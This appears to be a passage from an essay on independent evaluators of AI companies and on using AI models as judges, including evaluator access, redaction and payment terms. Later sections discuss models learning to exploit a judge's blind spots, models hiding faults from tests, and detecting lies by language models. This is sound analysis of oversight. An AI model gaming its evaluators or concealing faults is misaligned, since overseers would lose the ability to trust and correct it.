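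Apollo's rules on conversations are stricter. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing information from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say that it declined. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee without prior approval contacts the evaluators, they must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

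Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and complained that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. The approval rule could be especially harmful, because employees with something embarrassing to report have the most reason to avoid a conversation their employer knows about. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme but thinks it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

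### What METR could and couldn't publish

METR's first large assessment under these arrangements asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

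METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

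Readers therefore know that some evidence is hidden, which is more than outsiders learn about many private credit ratings. They still can't check whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly, which matters because METR says much of it could plausibly be read in several ways.

METR used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

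### Who pays the evaluators

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment of research speed, only free use of Anthropic's models. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover computing costs, devices and workspace.

The consulting firm Accenture will also evaluate Anthropic's models, but under a different arrangement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

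Issuers also pay credit-rating agencies, and the ratings failed worst where a few large banks brought most of the business. There are just as few leading AI companies, so an evaluator that depends on their fees can't easily afford to lose one. An evaluator that refuses payment avoids that problem, but the company still controls its access. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it could decline to invite an evaluator back after a harsh report.

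Goodfire is less clearly a certifier. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a contractor who helps to fix a model is a poor choice to certify it afterwards.

Raji and colleagues conclude from auditing in other fields that auditors need access to what they audit, clear standards, public reports, and independence in how they are chosen and paid. Clear standards may be the hardest of these to get. An organic food inspector checks a farm against written rules, but Cotra argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Without one, two honest evaluators with full access could reach opposite conclusions.

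Giving an auditor more access to a model doesn't always help. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internal workings they could see, how many questions they could ask and how much computing power they had. Access mattered most when the audited company might replace the model's real answer with a false one. More questions and computing power helped more than access did in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Seeing one internal layer was crucial for detecting lies by large language models, but seeing further layers added little.

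The first two tests used small models built for the experiment, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for Anthropic's or OpenAI's systems. But an evaluator who can't get deeper access may sometimes gain as much by asking for more tests.

### The case for borrowing these procedures

Many of the practical obstacles to studying human judges don't apply to AI judges. For example, an AI judge can read the same paper a thousand times, with or without a famous author's name, with no memory of earlier readings.

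Huber and colleagues had about 100 referees for each version of their paper. At an acceptance rate near 50%, the difference between two groups that size has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With 10,000 AI verdicts per version, the standard error would be 0.7 points, so even a small bias would show up. The verdicts would concern only one paper and one model, but repeating the test on hundreds of papers would cost little.

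After testing an AI judge, a company can also change its instructions and test it again the same day, whereas a medical college can't replace its examiners every month. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, longer instructions more than quadrupled the share of errors that Gemini found in machine-learning papers, while training has done little for human referees.

AI judges also have no colleagues to protect or rivals to mark down. They couldn't restore a doctor's licence out of sympathy for a fellow doctor, but they may have other biases that nobody has tested for.

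### The case against

An AI model also has no career to damage by judging badly. A referee who recommends nonsense may lose an editor's respect, and an online seller who cheats risks losing future sales. A model that approves a bad experiment faces no similar penalty, and its developer may replace it within months regardless of how well it judges. The developer has a reputation to protect, but that encourages careful judging only if somebody eventually discovers the mistake.

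Copies of an AI model also spread a fault much further than one person could. A careless referee damages a few dozen papers, and other referees are careless in different ways. If a company uses one model to judge all its research, the same blind spot affects all of those judgments.

The biggest difference is that training adapts an AI system's work to its judge. Human authors also write to please referees, but each receives only a modest number of verdicts in a career. A model can receive millions in training, and each one adjusts it towards whatever the judge rewards. A referee who misses 10% of fatal flaws does limited harm if authors make those flaws by accident, but could be useless against an author who has learned which flaws the referee misses.

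The human procedures were also often weak to begin with, as the studies of NeurIPS and the NIH showed. Society can tolerate their errors because researchers can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, and a bad paper that gets accepted usually does little damage. If an AI system's plan could cause a disaster, its overseers can't wait for the outcome to find out whether they judged it correctly.

These objections are strongest where the same judge both trains a system and certifies it, so developers could keep some judges and tests out of training. That helps, but developers can still make a separate test less reliable by using it to choose between models. Suppose half of all candidate models have a hidden fault, and the test catches 90% of the faulty ones and passes every sound one. If a company keeps making new models until one passes, that model has a one in 11 chance of being faulty. The chance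 is higher if the company's attempts to fix rejected models mostly teach the next ones to hide the fault.
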